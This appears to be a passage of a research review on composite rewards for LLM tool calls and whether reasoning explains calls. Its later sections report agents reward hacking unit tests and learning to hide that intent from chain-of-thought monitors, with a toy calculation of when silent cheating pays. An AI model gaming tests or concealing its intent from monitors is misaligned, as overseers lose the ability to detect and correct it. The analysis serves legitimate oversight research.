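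When a query needs a single call and every rollout in the group gets it wrong, SMV is zero for all of them, so their rewards differ only in CER. The rollout with the most helpful reasoning gets a positive advantage. Every token in that rollout shares the advantage, so training also makes its wrong call more likely.

Dropping the division would keep correctness and reasoning in the same proportion across groups. Advantages in the all-correct group would shrink to ±0.45, while the best rollout in the mixed group would have an advantage of 2.24. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried this with ToolRL's rewards in *GDPO*. The model learned to make correct calls about as well as one trained with their own method, but it didn't reliably learn the format.

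The paper's own method, GDPO, addresses another problem with adding rewards before comparing rollouts. Suppose there are two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, and the first rollout earns neither. GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the second rollout earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. GDPO converts each reward into advantages separately and then adds them, so earning both rewards counts twice as much as earning one. It then rescales the totals across the whole training batch.

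For R2IF, this would greatly increase the influence of the reasoning terms unless the developer reweighted them. With equal weights, the four rollouts in the table would get 3.59, 0.12, −0.86 and −2.86 before the final rescaling, and the correct call with thin reasoning would score close to zero. Liu and colleagues also recommend giving an easy reward only when the model has earned a harder one, since models tend to optimize the easy one whatever its weight. SMV already has such a condition, because only matching calls receive it, but CER does not.

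### Useful to a student, similar to a reference

CER rewards reasoning that helps a second model make the right call, and the quickest way to help is to state the answer. A line such as "location: San Francisco, CA" gives the second model a value to copy, and Somov and colleagues found that models are good at copying values from a text into a tool call. SMV adds an incentive to mention the format rule and the conversion. Together, the two terms favour text that gives the right values and justifies them from the tool description, which a developer would probably find helpful.

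The reason a model writes for a tool call may not be what caused the call. In the earlier Celsius example, the model chose its unit because of the developer's sample but wrote that Celsius is the most widely used unit. If the reference call also uses Celsius, the student reads this reasoning, sends "celsius" and succeeds, so CER is high even though the reasoning leaves out the sample. SMV could not detect the omission either, because its reference document comes from a model that had already seen the correct call and worked backwards to a rule that would support it. Similarity scores are also imprecise, and a sentence saying that the location doesn't need a state might score well against one saying that it does.

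Every reward described so far depends only on the query, the tools, the reasoning and the call. Unlike the editing experiments, none of these rewards tests whether different reasoning would have changed the policy's call.

CER runs a similar experiment, but on the student. Cheng and colleagues write that it measures whether the reasoning can guide the policy as well as the student, but the formula doesn't include the policy's own response to the text. A better test would compare how the policy continues with and without its own reasoning. CER might still indirectly make the call depend more, causally, on the reasoning, since the policy reads the same clearly stated values before it writes the call. Testing this would require editing the reasoning, as Mouseli and Moayedi did with the file-lock agents.

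### A penalty for ending on another function

A reward can also target consistency between the reasoning and the call. *From Large to Super-Tiny* (2025) describes how a team trained small models for a dialogue system with 74 functions. During reinforcement learning, the team noticed that the model tended to guess the answer, and its reasoning had no connection to its call. They changed the reward to require that the last function named in the reasoning be the function called.

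The score for the answer has five levels:

- 2 for a correct answer
- −1.2 for the right function with at least one correct parameter name and value
- −1.25 for the right function with at least one correct parameter name
- −1.5 for other wrong answers
- −2 for an answer that is missing, unreadable or outside the list of functions, or for reasoning that does not end with the function called

A valid format earns a separate point. A correct call that doesn't match the reasoning before it gets the lowest level of reward, below a wrong call that does match, so every higher level requires consistency.

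In the paper's example, the user mentions "New York". Under the old reward, the model reasons that the user may want to hear Taylor Swift's "Welcome to New York", then looks up New York in an encyclopedia. Under the new reward, it makes the same call, but first reasons that the user may want facts about New York from the `encyclopedia` function. A reader can now predict the function from the reasoning. But since only the text changed, the model may have learned only to write a better rationalisation.

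The paper reports that the rule solved the problem of guessing. The model may have satisfied the rule by following its reasoning, or by fitting its reasoning to a call it was going to make anyway. The rule also covers only the function's name, so the model only has to repeat a word, as with the decision tags in Wang's poker study. If its reasoning ends with the weather function and it then calls that function, it satisfies the rule whether it sends Fahrenheit or Celsius, and for whatever reason.

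The team trained with a variant of the Reinforce++ algorithm instead of GRPO. The training worked well on models with seven billion parameters, but models with half a billion tended to produce shorter or meaningless reasoning. The team therefore had the small models learn from a trained larger model before training them with reinforcement learning.

*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) uses a judge model for a broader check on agents that work with images. The judge checks whether the intent stated before a call and the call itself both pursue a piece of evidence that the task requires. After the tool responds, it checks whether the agent's next reasoning reflects that evidence. The judge can detect mismatches that a search for function names would miss, but like that search, it has access only to the text and the call.

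### Training the model to react to edits

*Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) builds the editing experiment into training. The method adds a term to the loss, the quantity that ordinary training minimizes, instead of rewarding sampled attempts.

The model first writes reasoning T and an answer Y to a question X. A second model, the editor, makes a small change that should break the logic, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. A checker confirms that the original reasoning was valid and that the edited version, T′, is not. The model then computes the probabilities of its possible answers after each version, and training minimises

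L = L_task − λ × KL(p(Y | T, X) ‖ p(Y | T′, X))

L_task is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of answer probabilities differ, and λ weights this difference. The KL term is subtracted, so the model lowers its loss by responding more strongly to the edit.

On grade-school mathematics problems, editing the reasoning changed 22.4% of a conventionally trained model's correct answers, compared with 85.1% after the new training. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 81.3% to 80.5%. After training that graded the reasoning steps but used no edits, editing the reasoning changed 52.3% of correct answers, so rewarding good steps may increase dependence on them as a side effect.

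A model might learn to recognise the edits instead of relying on its reasoning. When Akter and colleagues always made the same kinds of swap, sensitivity rose only to 71.3%, and they considered that version easy to game. A model trained with the full method changed its answer 64% to 76% of the time when tested on types of edit that were absent from training. To check that a model is not simply unstable, they also measured how often its answer stays the same after a paraphrase, much like the placebo edits described earlier.

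The loss rewards any change in the answer, sensible or not. In one example, an edit replaces a reasoning step that comes to 12 with 20 + 8. The conventional model still answers 12, while the specially trained one answers 28. The edited reasoning causes the new answer in a useful way here, but a model could lower its loss just as well by changing its answer arbitrarily whenever its reasoning looks damaged. The conventional model's 12 was also the right answer, so a model that resists bad arguments, like the one in *Agentic Critical Training*, would score worse on this measure.

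Akter and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, logic, question answering and code, but not on tool calls. A version for the weather application could change "San Francisco, CA" to "San Jose, CA" in the reasoning and reward the policy if the location in its call also changed. *Why2Speak* used a similar idea as a bonus in reinforcement learning for decisions about when to speak, and found no clear sign that it made the decisions depend more on the reasoning.

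Cheng and colleagues trained R2IF's student with Akter's method so that the student would follow the reasoning it was given. They did not use the method on the policy, whose calls the reasoning is supposed to explain.

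## Training experiments with composite rewards for tool calls

R2IF's composite reward could improve a model's calls, its reasoning, or both, so Cheng and colleagues measured the two separately. They scored the calls on BFCL and ACEBench. They scored the reasoning with the same student model that supplies part of the reward, and also asked a few people to rate the reasoning.

### How much R2IF improved the calls

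The training set had 2,500 queries from ToolACE, a synthetic tool-use dataset, in five groups of about equal size. Queries in four groups needed one or more calls and had one or more tools available. In the fifth group, no tool was suitable. Three Qwen2.5 models and Llama3.2-3B first went through supervised fine-tuning as a "warm start", learning to imitate worked examples, and then trained with GRPO.

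The four baselines were the untrained model, fine-tuning alone on reasoning written by GPT-4o, GRPO with only the binary reward, and GRPO with ToolRL's partial credit. The table gives overall accuracy on BFCL's single-turn cases, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Binary reward | ToolRL | R2IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.83 | 47.14 | 56.72 | 54.04 | 54.39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.68 | 51.76 | 56.74 | 51.44 | 57.71 |
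| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.47 | 67.96 | 70.65 | 71.57 | 72.14 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 37.59 | 56.41 | 64.26 | 66.26 | 72.21 |

The paper's headline gain of 34.62 points compares R2IF with the untrained Llama model. ToolRL, the best alternative, gained 28.67 points over the same model, so R2IF led it by 5.95 points. R2IF's lead over the best alternative was only 0.97 and 0.57 points on the two larger Qwen models, and on the smallest Qwen model the plain binary reward scored 2.33 points higher than R2IF.

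The overall score averages the scores for Non-Live queries, Live queries (which come from real users), and irrelevance cases, where the model should decline to call a tool. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the irrelevance cases account for the whole improvement over the untrained model. Its irrelevance score rose from 78.62 to 96.17, while its Non-Live score fell slightly and its Live score rose by half a point. Llama's lead over ToolRL is more impressive because it comes mostly from Live queries, where accuracy rose from 45.00% to 56.23%.

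On ACEBench, R2IF had the highest overall score for all four models, with leads of 0.40 to 3.07 points. Its lead on Qwen2.5-3B may be smaller than the effect of a single test case. The scores on ACEBench's irrelevant queries are all multiples of 2, which suggests about 50 such cases, and with 50, each one would change the overall score by 0.67 points.

A further test used 50 multi-turn cases. The R2IF version of Llama solved five, compared with four for the fine-tuned version and two for ToolRL. On Qwen2.5-7B, R2IF and ToolRL solved eight each. These results can't support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the method remains effective over several turns, because R2IF solved only one more case than fine-tuning on Llama, and with R2IF both models failed at least 42 of the 50 cases.

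### The warm start and the two reasoning rewards

To find out which parts of R2IF mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| Version | Llama3.2-3B, BFCL | Llama3.2-3B, ACEBench | Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL | Qwen2.5-7B, ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R2IF | 72.21 | 72.90 | 72.14 | 77.17 |
| Without SMV | 69.26 | 72.40 | 71.99 | 76.90 |
| Without CER | 68.35 | 70.60 | 71.84 | 76.57 |
| Without warm start | 66.00 | 67.33 | 68.91 | 74.93 |

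Both reasoning rewards raised Llama's score on BFCL, but neither raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by more than 0.6 points on either benchmark. The warm start had the largest effect on every reported score. Without it, R2IF scored below ToolRL on BFCL for both models.

R2IF's warm start, in which it first imitated examples, weakens the comparison with the baselines. The paper describes the binary and ToolRL baselines as GRPO training and mentions no warm start for them. If they had none, R2IF's lead may come partly or wholly from those examples. A warm start followed by the binary reward alone would settle this, but the ablations always keep at least one reasoning reward.

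In another comparison, Cheng and colleagues added CER and SMV to ToolRL's reward. Llama gained 8.27 points on ACEBench and 0.47 on BFCL, while Qwen2.5-3B gained 5.70 on BFCL and lost 0.10 on ACEBench. The researchers call these gains consistent, but two of the four changes are close to zero.

The rewards also changed how much the models wrote. On BFCL, the binary reward cut Qwen2.5-3B's average reasoning from 245 tokens to 143 and Llama's from 119 to 99, and ToolRL had a similar effect. R2IF raised the averages to 278 and 163, which was still shorter than after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's reasoning. Rewarding only the call evidently allowed the reasoning to shrink, and rewarding the content of the reasoning reversed this.

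### What ACE measures

Average CoT Effectiveness, or ACE, is the mean of the CER quantity over a test set:

ACE = (1/N) Σ [v(R_i | Q_i, T_i) − v_base(Q_i, T_i)]

Here N is the number of test cases and, as in CER, v and v_base are the student's success rates with and without the policy's reasoning. If the student makes the right call 70% of the time without the reasoning and 50% with it, the score is −0.2. A negative score means that the reasoning lowered the student's success rate. The policy's own calls may still have been right, and the policy may still have followed its reasoning.

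| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Binary reward | ToolRL | R2IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BFCL | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BFCL | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| Llama3.2-3B, BFCL | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ACEBench | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ACEBench | −0.35 | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.29 |
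| Llama3.2-3B, ACEBench | −0.44 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.28 |

R2IF has the best score in every row. (The paper says ACE also turned positive for the 7-billion-parameter model, but its table has no row for that model.)

The binary reward had no consistent effect on how useful the reasoning was to the student. On BFCL, it made Qwen2.5-3B's calls more accurate but its reasoning less useful, with ACE falling from −0.07 to −0.22. Cheng and colleagues infer that the model had started relying on simple rules and shallow reasoning. Its reasoning had also become 42% shorter, so the student had less to work from. But Llama's reasoning became shorter too, and its ACE rose from −0.20 to −0.12, so these results don't support a general claim that rewarding only correctness makes reasoning worse.

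R2IF's two positive scores come largely from the irrelevance cases, where no call was needed. For Qwen2.5-3B, ACE was −0.11 on Non-Live queries, −0.03 on Live queries and 0.18 on irrelevance, so its reasoning helped the student decline to call a tool but didn't help it make calls. Llama's scores in the same categories were −0.05, 0.07 and 0.14. Its 0.07 on Live queries is the only positive value in the BFCL table for cases that needed a call.

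The ACEBench results are stranger. Reasoning from the binary-trained Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.75 on single-turn cases. A success rate can't be below zero, so the student must have succeeded at least 75% of the time without any policy's reasoning. No trained policy scored above 57.5% on those cases, and the student is a fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B. Either the student's training prepared it unusually well for these queries, or the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

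R2IF's reasoning on Llama scored −0.66 on the same cases. Since the baseline can't exceed 100%, the student succeeded at most 34% of the time after reading that reasoning, while the policy that wrote it made the right call 51% of the time. If the scores are comparable, the policy got some calls right that the student couldn't recover from the text. The policy may have used something it didn't write down, or the student may be bad at using another model's reasoning.

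### The student as trainer and examiner

ACE is also the quantity that CER rewards, computed with the same student. A model trained to raise this student's success rate should score well on ACE, so R2IF's lead shows that the training achieved its objective but is not independent evidence of better reasoning. The test queries were new, which rules out simple memorisation, but the policy may have learned phrasing that suits this particular student.

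A second student model from another family would provide a better test of whether reasoning is effective. The Qwen candidates nearly always declined to call a function when they continued from supplied reasoning. But when untrained Qwen2.5-3B wrote its own reasoning, it made the right call on about a third of BFCL's Non-Live and Live queries. Whether a passage of reasoning counts as effective therefore depends heavily on which model continues from it.

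Even with a perfect reader, ACE would not measure faithfulness. Like CER, it can reward a false justification that contains the right value. It can also penalise reasoning that did cause the call. For example, if the policy sends "San Francisco" because it reasoned that the weather tool needs only a city, the student copies the mistake and ACE falls. R2IF's prompt makes copying easy by having the model name the chosen function and then analyse each argument.

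### Eight raters

Cheng and colleagues also asked eight people to judge reasoning from the Llama versions, on five tasks each, using the framework of Bhambri and colleagues. The paper doesn't state the rating scale, which was presumably 1 to 5, as in Bhambri and colleagues' study.

| Dimension | Untrained | Binary reward | ToolRL | R2IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 2.825 | 2.450 | 2.875 | 4.850 |
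| Comprehensibility | 3.150 | 2.725 | 3.300 | 4.825 |
| Interpretability | 2.875 | 2.575 | 2.900 | 4.800 |
| Faithfulness | 2.775 | 2.275 | 2.650 | 4.775 |

The differences between R2IF and the others are large and statistically significant, even with so few raters. The raters preferred text that gives the required format, the conversion and the value for each argument. Such text helps a developer check a call against a tool description.

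Raters judging faithfulness can see whether the reasoning fits the query and the call, but they can't tell whether the policy would have made the same call after different reasoning, or whether something the text leaves out influenced the call. R2IF's four average ratings are within 0.075 points of one another, which suggests that the raters formed one general impression instead of judging four separate properties. The paper reports good internal reliability (Cronbach's alpha above 0.7), but this only means that the ratings within each dimension tended to agree.

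The ratings and ACE also disagree about the binary reward. Raters scored the binary-trained Llama's reasoning as less faithful than the untrained model's, but its ACE was higher on both benchmarks. At most one of these measures can be tracking faithfulness, and possibly neither is. The study left out the fine-tuned version, so we can't tell from it how much of R2IF's appeal comes from imitating well-presented examples.

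### A judge's score added to the reward

In *AWPO*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reward good reasoning more directly. A judge model scored each rollout's reasoning from 0 to 1 for coherence, logic, completeness and factual accuracy, and they added this score to a reward like ToolRL's.

Adding the two rewards together made little difference overall. In an ablation that trained directly on the sum, BFCL accuracy was 1.11 points higher than ToolRL's for Qwen3-4B, 0.14 higher for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.09 lower for Qwen3-8B. The ablation also kept two other changes to the training algorithm, so the small gains may not come from the judge. Lin and colleagues attribute the weak result to conflict between the two rewards.

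Their full method calculates advantages with and without the judge's score and mixes the two in proportions that vary by group. It ignores the judge once a group's calls have reached the maximum score. In R2IF, by contrast, the reasoning rewards alone determine the advantages when every call is correct. With this method, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on multi-turn tasks reached 52.12%, compared with 41.62% for ToolRL. The untrained model scored 48.00%, so the comparison with ToolRL overstates how much the training helped.

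Although the paper describes the method as enhancing "reasoning fidelity", its main results are all accuracy scores. They show that training with a judge's assessments can improve tool calls under some conditions, but not whether the reasoning improved, even by the judge's standard.

### Rewards for links between thought and action

Search agents provide fuller evidence, because a search query is a tool call and its results feed into the next round of reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) scored three links in agents built on Qwen2.5-7B: whether each query follows from the thought before it, whether the next thought uses the results, and whether the last thought supports the answer. The table gives averages over seven question sets.

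| Reward | Correct answers | Thought to query | Results to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0.431 | 0.846 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Correct answer and format | 0.436 | 0.764 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| Correct answer and use of results | 0.447 | 0.842 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Correct answer and both later links | 0.445 | 0.856 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

The agent with a format reward answered slightly more questions correctly, but all three of its links were weaker. The researchers read its transcripts and found that it often went straight from one set of results to the next search without discussing the results. It tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer, which explains the very low score in the last column. A transcript can evidently follow the required format even when its reasoning has little effect on what the agent does.

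The new rewards improved the use of tool results, but the same model supplied the reward and scored this use after training, so the gain has the same weakness as R2IF's ACE. The model had 91% agreement with one author's labels on 100 examples. This supports its scoring in general, but the agent could still have learned to exploit its errors.

The score for the link from thought to query, which matters most for explaining a call, hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues had left this link out of the reward because its score was already high. Their two automatic measures of it agreed on 94.7% of cases from one question set, but only because almost every case passed both. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.058, where 1 is perfect. A high score on this link is therefore weak evidence that the thought and query are consistent, let alone that the thought explains the call.

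The timing of the reward for using results also mattered. When it applied from the start of training, that link reached 0.766 and answer accuracy was 0.433. When the researchers phased it in after the first pass through the data, the link was 0.697 and accuracy was 0.447. They call the first outcome reward hacking, but it could also be an ordinary trade-off, since the agent still answered about as well as the one rewarded only for correct answers.

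Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that operates a phone, with a reward for agreement between its thought and its action (*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*). Rules score whether each action matches the stated intention, and vague reasoning gets a neutral score. About two-fifths of the test consists of "trap" steps, where the agent should go back or stop because, for example, something covers the screen or the goal has changed.

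With ordinary GRPO, the consistency reward raised success on trap steps by 1.48 percentage points but lowered success on ordinary steps by 1.78. With the researchers' modified version of GRPO, it raised success on trap steps by 1.63 points and lowered success on ordinary steps by 0.73. The paper's headline gain on trap steps, from 13.88% to 80.21%, came mostly from supervised fine-tuning, which alone reached 71.20%. These success rates don't measure how often the model's actions contradicted its reasoning before or after training.

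The study found that under ordinary GRPO, the share of advantages very close to zero grew from 14% to 48% because more groups contained rollouts with equal rewards, which confirms a concern about group-based training.

*FrameThinker* (2025) is a method for agents that select frames from long videos. Its first version gave a bonus for every action, whatever the outcome, and the paper warns that a model can respond by repeating one action while its reasoning collapses into meaningless text. The final version gives the bonus only when the answer is correct, and a separate check stops attempts whose actions don't fit the reasoning.

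### Reasoning in the examples a model imitates

The warm start was important in R2IF, which raises the question of what models learn from the reasoning in training examples. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PRIOR*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that could zoom into images and run code. They fine-tuned it on examples, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

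One experiment shortened the reasoning before each call by about half, removing sentences from the middle and leaving the questions, calls, results and answers unchanged. After reinforcement learning, average accuracy was 65.85% with the shortened examples and 67.92% with the intact ones, and the shortened examples gave lower accuracy on all five benchmarks. Training made twice as many passes over the shortened set to equalise the amount of reasoning seen, so the extra repetition may explain part of the difference.

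They also selected the examples with the longest average reasoning per call. This raised the share of tool and argument choices that a judge model rated appropriate after reinforcement learning, from 21.5% to 35.5% on one benchmark and from 57.1% to 65.6% on another. The share of first calls rated as justified fell from 62.5% to 46.9% on the first benchmark but rose from 18.2% to 43.8% on the second. Most of these percentages are consistent with samples of about 32 transcripts, so they are rough.

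The same paper offers a simple model of which calls survive this kind of training. If I is the probability of using a tool, C the accuracy when the model uses one and D the accuracy when it doesn't, then

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use grows only while attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them. The equation doesn't include the stated reason for a call, so reasoning can affect which behavior training keeps only by changing how often attempts succeed.

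These experiments show that reasoning in the training examples affects later tool calls, but not that a particular call depends on the reasoning just before it. A model could learn when to zoom from well-explained examples, and afterwards make the same choice whatever reasoning it writes.

Reasoning can also make calls worse. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools with and without a reasoning step, keeping the data and reward the same. Training without reasoning moderately increased tool hallucination, in which a model calls a tool when no suitable one is available, and training with reasoning increased it much more sharply. This resembles Qi's finding that long reasoning led small models to invent functions.

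Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action in Arabic*, taught a very small model to reason before calling functions in Arabic, using only supervised training. On 240 test samples, the model always wrote reasoning first and chose the right function 99.2% of the time. They take this as a sign that reasoning improves the alignment of calls. But the evaluation checks only that some reasoning is present and that the call is correct, so a model that wrote irrelevant text before the same calls would get the same score.

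### The missing before-and-after tests

None of these studies tests a tool-calling model both before and after training with a composite reward by editing its reasoning, training a probe or planting a cue. *Why2Speak* edited reasoning before and after training, but it studied decisions about when to join a conversation.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* has the closest design. It trained models on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% just by following them. At intervals during training, the researchers changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the written reasoning and measured how much each change affected the answer. Their methods for making answers depend on the reasoning reduced the prompt's direct influence compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. One also made the model substantially more accurate when the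 hint was wrong.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) offers an easier preliminary check for agents, which is to test whether a passage of reasoning can be matched to the prompt that produced it, out of 64 prompts. If training has reduced the reasoning to a template, the success rate falls towards chance, about 1.6%. Reasoning that fails this check can't explain individual calls, but it may have no effect on them even if it passes, since a model can mention San Francisco in its reasoning and then ignore that reasoning when it makes the call.

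The five Llama versions in the R2IF experiment would be good subjects for the full set of tests, as would a sixth trained with the warm start and only the binary reward. Researchers could change the "City, State" rule in the reasoning and see whether the location in the call changes. Changing the location itself would be too easy a test, because models readily copy values into arguments. Researchers could also train a separate probe on each version to test whether the choice of function can be read from the model's activations before the reasoning starts. The probe would have to beat a classifier given only the prompt.

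To test disclosure, researchers could add the Celsius sample to the developer's instructions and count how often each version of the model mentions the sample when it changes the model's choice of unit. R2IF might do worse than the binary reward on this test. Its SMV component rewards reasons that match the tool description, so a model could learn to cite the description even when the sample determined its choice.

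## Evidence on rewards that grade the reasoning text

R2IF rewards a model for what its reasoning contains. Large AI companies mostly try to avoid this with their general reasoning models. OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought directly during reinforcement learning. According to its safety report, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. The worry is that a model will learn to write whatever the grader prefers, which would make its reasoning less useful to other readers.

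### A penalty for admitting to cheating

The best-known evidence for this worry is a study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, which OpenAI published in March 2025. Their agent received a partly written code repository and had to make all the unit tests pass. It alternated between writing reasoning and taking actions such as viewing or editing files, much as a tool-calling agent does. During training, it found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all the environments. It often wrote down its plan to cheat, and a monitor that read its reasoning, actions and outputs was very good at flagging the cheating.

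Baker and colleagues then reduced the agent's reward when the monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The agent learned to leave that intention out of its reasoning and kept cheating.

The result is also evidence about whether the agent's cheating depended on its written reasoning. If the agent had needed an explicit plan to cheat, suppressing the plan should have stopped the cheating. The cheating continued, so the agent could evidently cheat without writing its intention in a form the monitor recognised.

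### The Gemini training run

Google reported a similar effect in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Features of the solutions that Google associates with cheating became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop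 in mentions of cheating in the first run.

The safety report describes the 61% figure as a fall in the frequency of words related to cheating, which is different from a fall in the number of shortcuts the model acknowledged. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early in training and the 26% rise applies to shortcuts as a whole, so that it took 1,260 later. Unacknowledged shortcuts would have risen from 112 to about 459, and acknowledged ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801, a drop of only 10%. The model must therefore have reduced its use of cheating vocabulary much more than it reduced the number of shortcuts it acknowledged. It may have acknowledged many of them more briefly or in milder terms.

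For a monitor that relies on the reasoning, the share of cases where the reasoning contains no admission matters most. By the end of the run, that share was more than a third.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI discovered a similar mistake in 2026, using a new automated system that searches past training runs. During some of the reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the language models that graded each attempt could see the reasoning text. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

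*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examines the evidence for this conclusion. OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft. OpenAI's two main arguments were that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' scores on the monitorability tests by Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

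Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. It estimates that the investigation removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too narrow for either test to detect.

The affected grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader had marked down only the attempts that mentioned it, the penalty would have reached about 15 in every million attempts. This would hardly have changed the average grade or a score based on planted hints and failed tools, but the model might still have learned to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that training suppressed such statements.

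The comparison of graders could not have detected such an effect. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with blind graders, which did not see it, about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. If two blind graders disagree 3% of the time, an effect on 1% of scores would be indistinguishable from their usual disagreement.

A small effect can still matter when training is very large. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader used 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed its score in 1% of those cases, the affected text would come to

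0.01 × 0.015 × 10¹³ = 1.5 × 10⁹ tokens

The accidental grading may have affected more samples than most experiments on graded reasoning have used in total. However, OpenAI also ran experiments that graded the reasoning deliberately, and all but one affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model. The properties studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change much. According to the review, this evidence holds for those properties, but others might change faster.

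Anthropic also accidentally let graders see the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting it had not been a top priority.

### When silence pays

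The Google and OpenAI results probably differ because the graders responded differently to the reasoning. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an agent can earn G by cheating and H on average by working honestly. The grader subtracts a penalty k when it detects cheating, with probability q_open if the reasoning admits it and q_silent if it doesn't. The expected rewards are

open cheating: G − q_open × k

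silent cheating: G − q_silent × k

honest work: H

Take G = 1, H = 0.3 and k = 0.8. If the grader catches 90% of open cheats but only 20% of silent ones, open cheating earns 0.28, honest work 0.3 and silent cheating 0.84, so the penalty mostly teaches silence. If the grader also examines the code well enough to catch 90% of silent cheats, both kinds earn 0.28 and honesty pays best. (The numbers are invented.)

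In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the penalty depended on what the monitor found in the reasoning, so a penalty was much more likely when the reasoning admitted the shortcut (q_open) than when it didn't (q_silent). The shortcut penalty in the Gemini run seems to have worked the same way. OpenAI's graders gave similar scores with or without access to the reasoning, so q_open and q_silent were close on average, and the model gained little by leaving out an admission.

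Differences in scale and measurement may also have contributed. The accident at OpenAI affected a small share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, and OpenAI assessed it with broad tests. Google counted silent shortcuts in the run itself, which is a much more direct way to detect the damage a shortcut penalty would cause.

The models may also differ. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* reports that Gemini models have more control over what their reasoning contains than OpenAI's models do. A model that can already avoid a topic on request might learn more quickly to avoid it for a reward, but this is a guess, since neither company has run the other's experiment.

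### Rewards that score only the outcome

Redwood Research points to evidence that rewards for a model's outputs can affect its reasoning even when the grader cannot see that reasoning. Redwood considers it very plausible that this spillover matters more than OpenAI's accident did. Rewards that grade only outputs therefore need testing as well.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked monitorability while training two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The reward depended only on answer correctness and format. Each run used GRPO for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following (tasks in which the model must satisfy stated constraints), or a mixture of these. In the main tests, they planted hints in questions and asked a monitor to detect the hints' influence from the model's reasoning.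 The table shows changes in g-mean², the 0-to-1 monitorability score described earlier, averaged over both models.

| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

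Monitorability improved early in training without being rewarded. The later gains were smaller, which fits Anthropic's finding that disclosure rose and then levelled off. However, the method exaggerates this difference, because Xiong and colleagues measured later progress against the best result from the first 300 steps, a peak that will partly reflect luck.

Monitorability depended heavily on the choice of training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained on everything except instruction following for 600 steps, then on instruction following alone for another 600. Without instruction-following data, monitorability peaked at 0.542 for Qwen3-4B and 0.420 for the smaller model. With the extra stage, it reached 0.639 and 0.566, respectively. The researchers did not run a control with the same number of extra steps on the original mixture, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

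More capable models were not reliably easier to monitor. Training only on instruction following made the smaller model more monitorable but much worse at other tasks. Raising its response limit during mathematics training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved its performance but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. Its monitorability score was 0.21 after training on hard problems, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones, perhaps because it solved too few of the hard problems to learn much.

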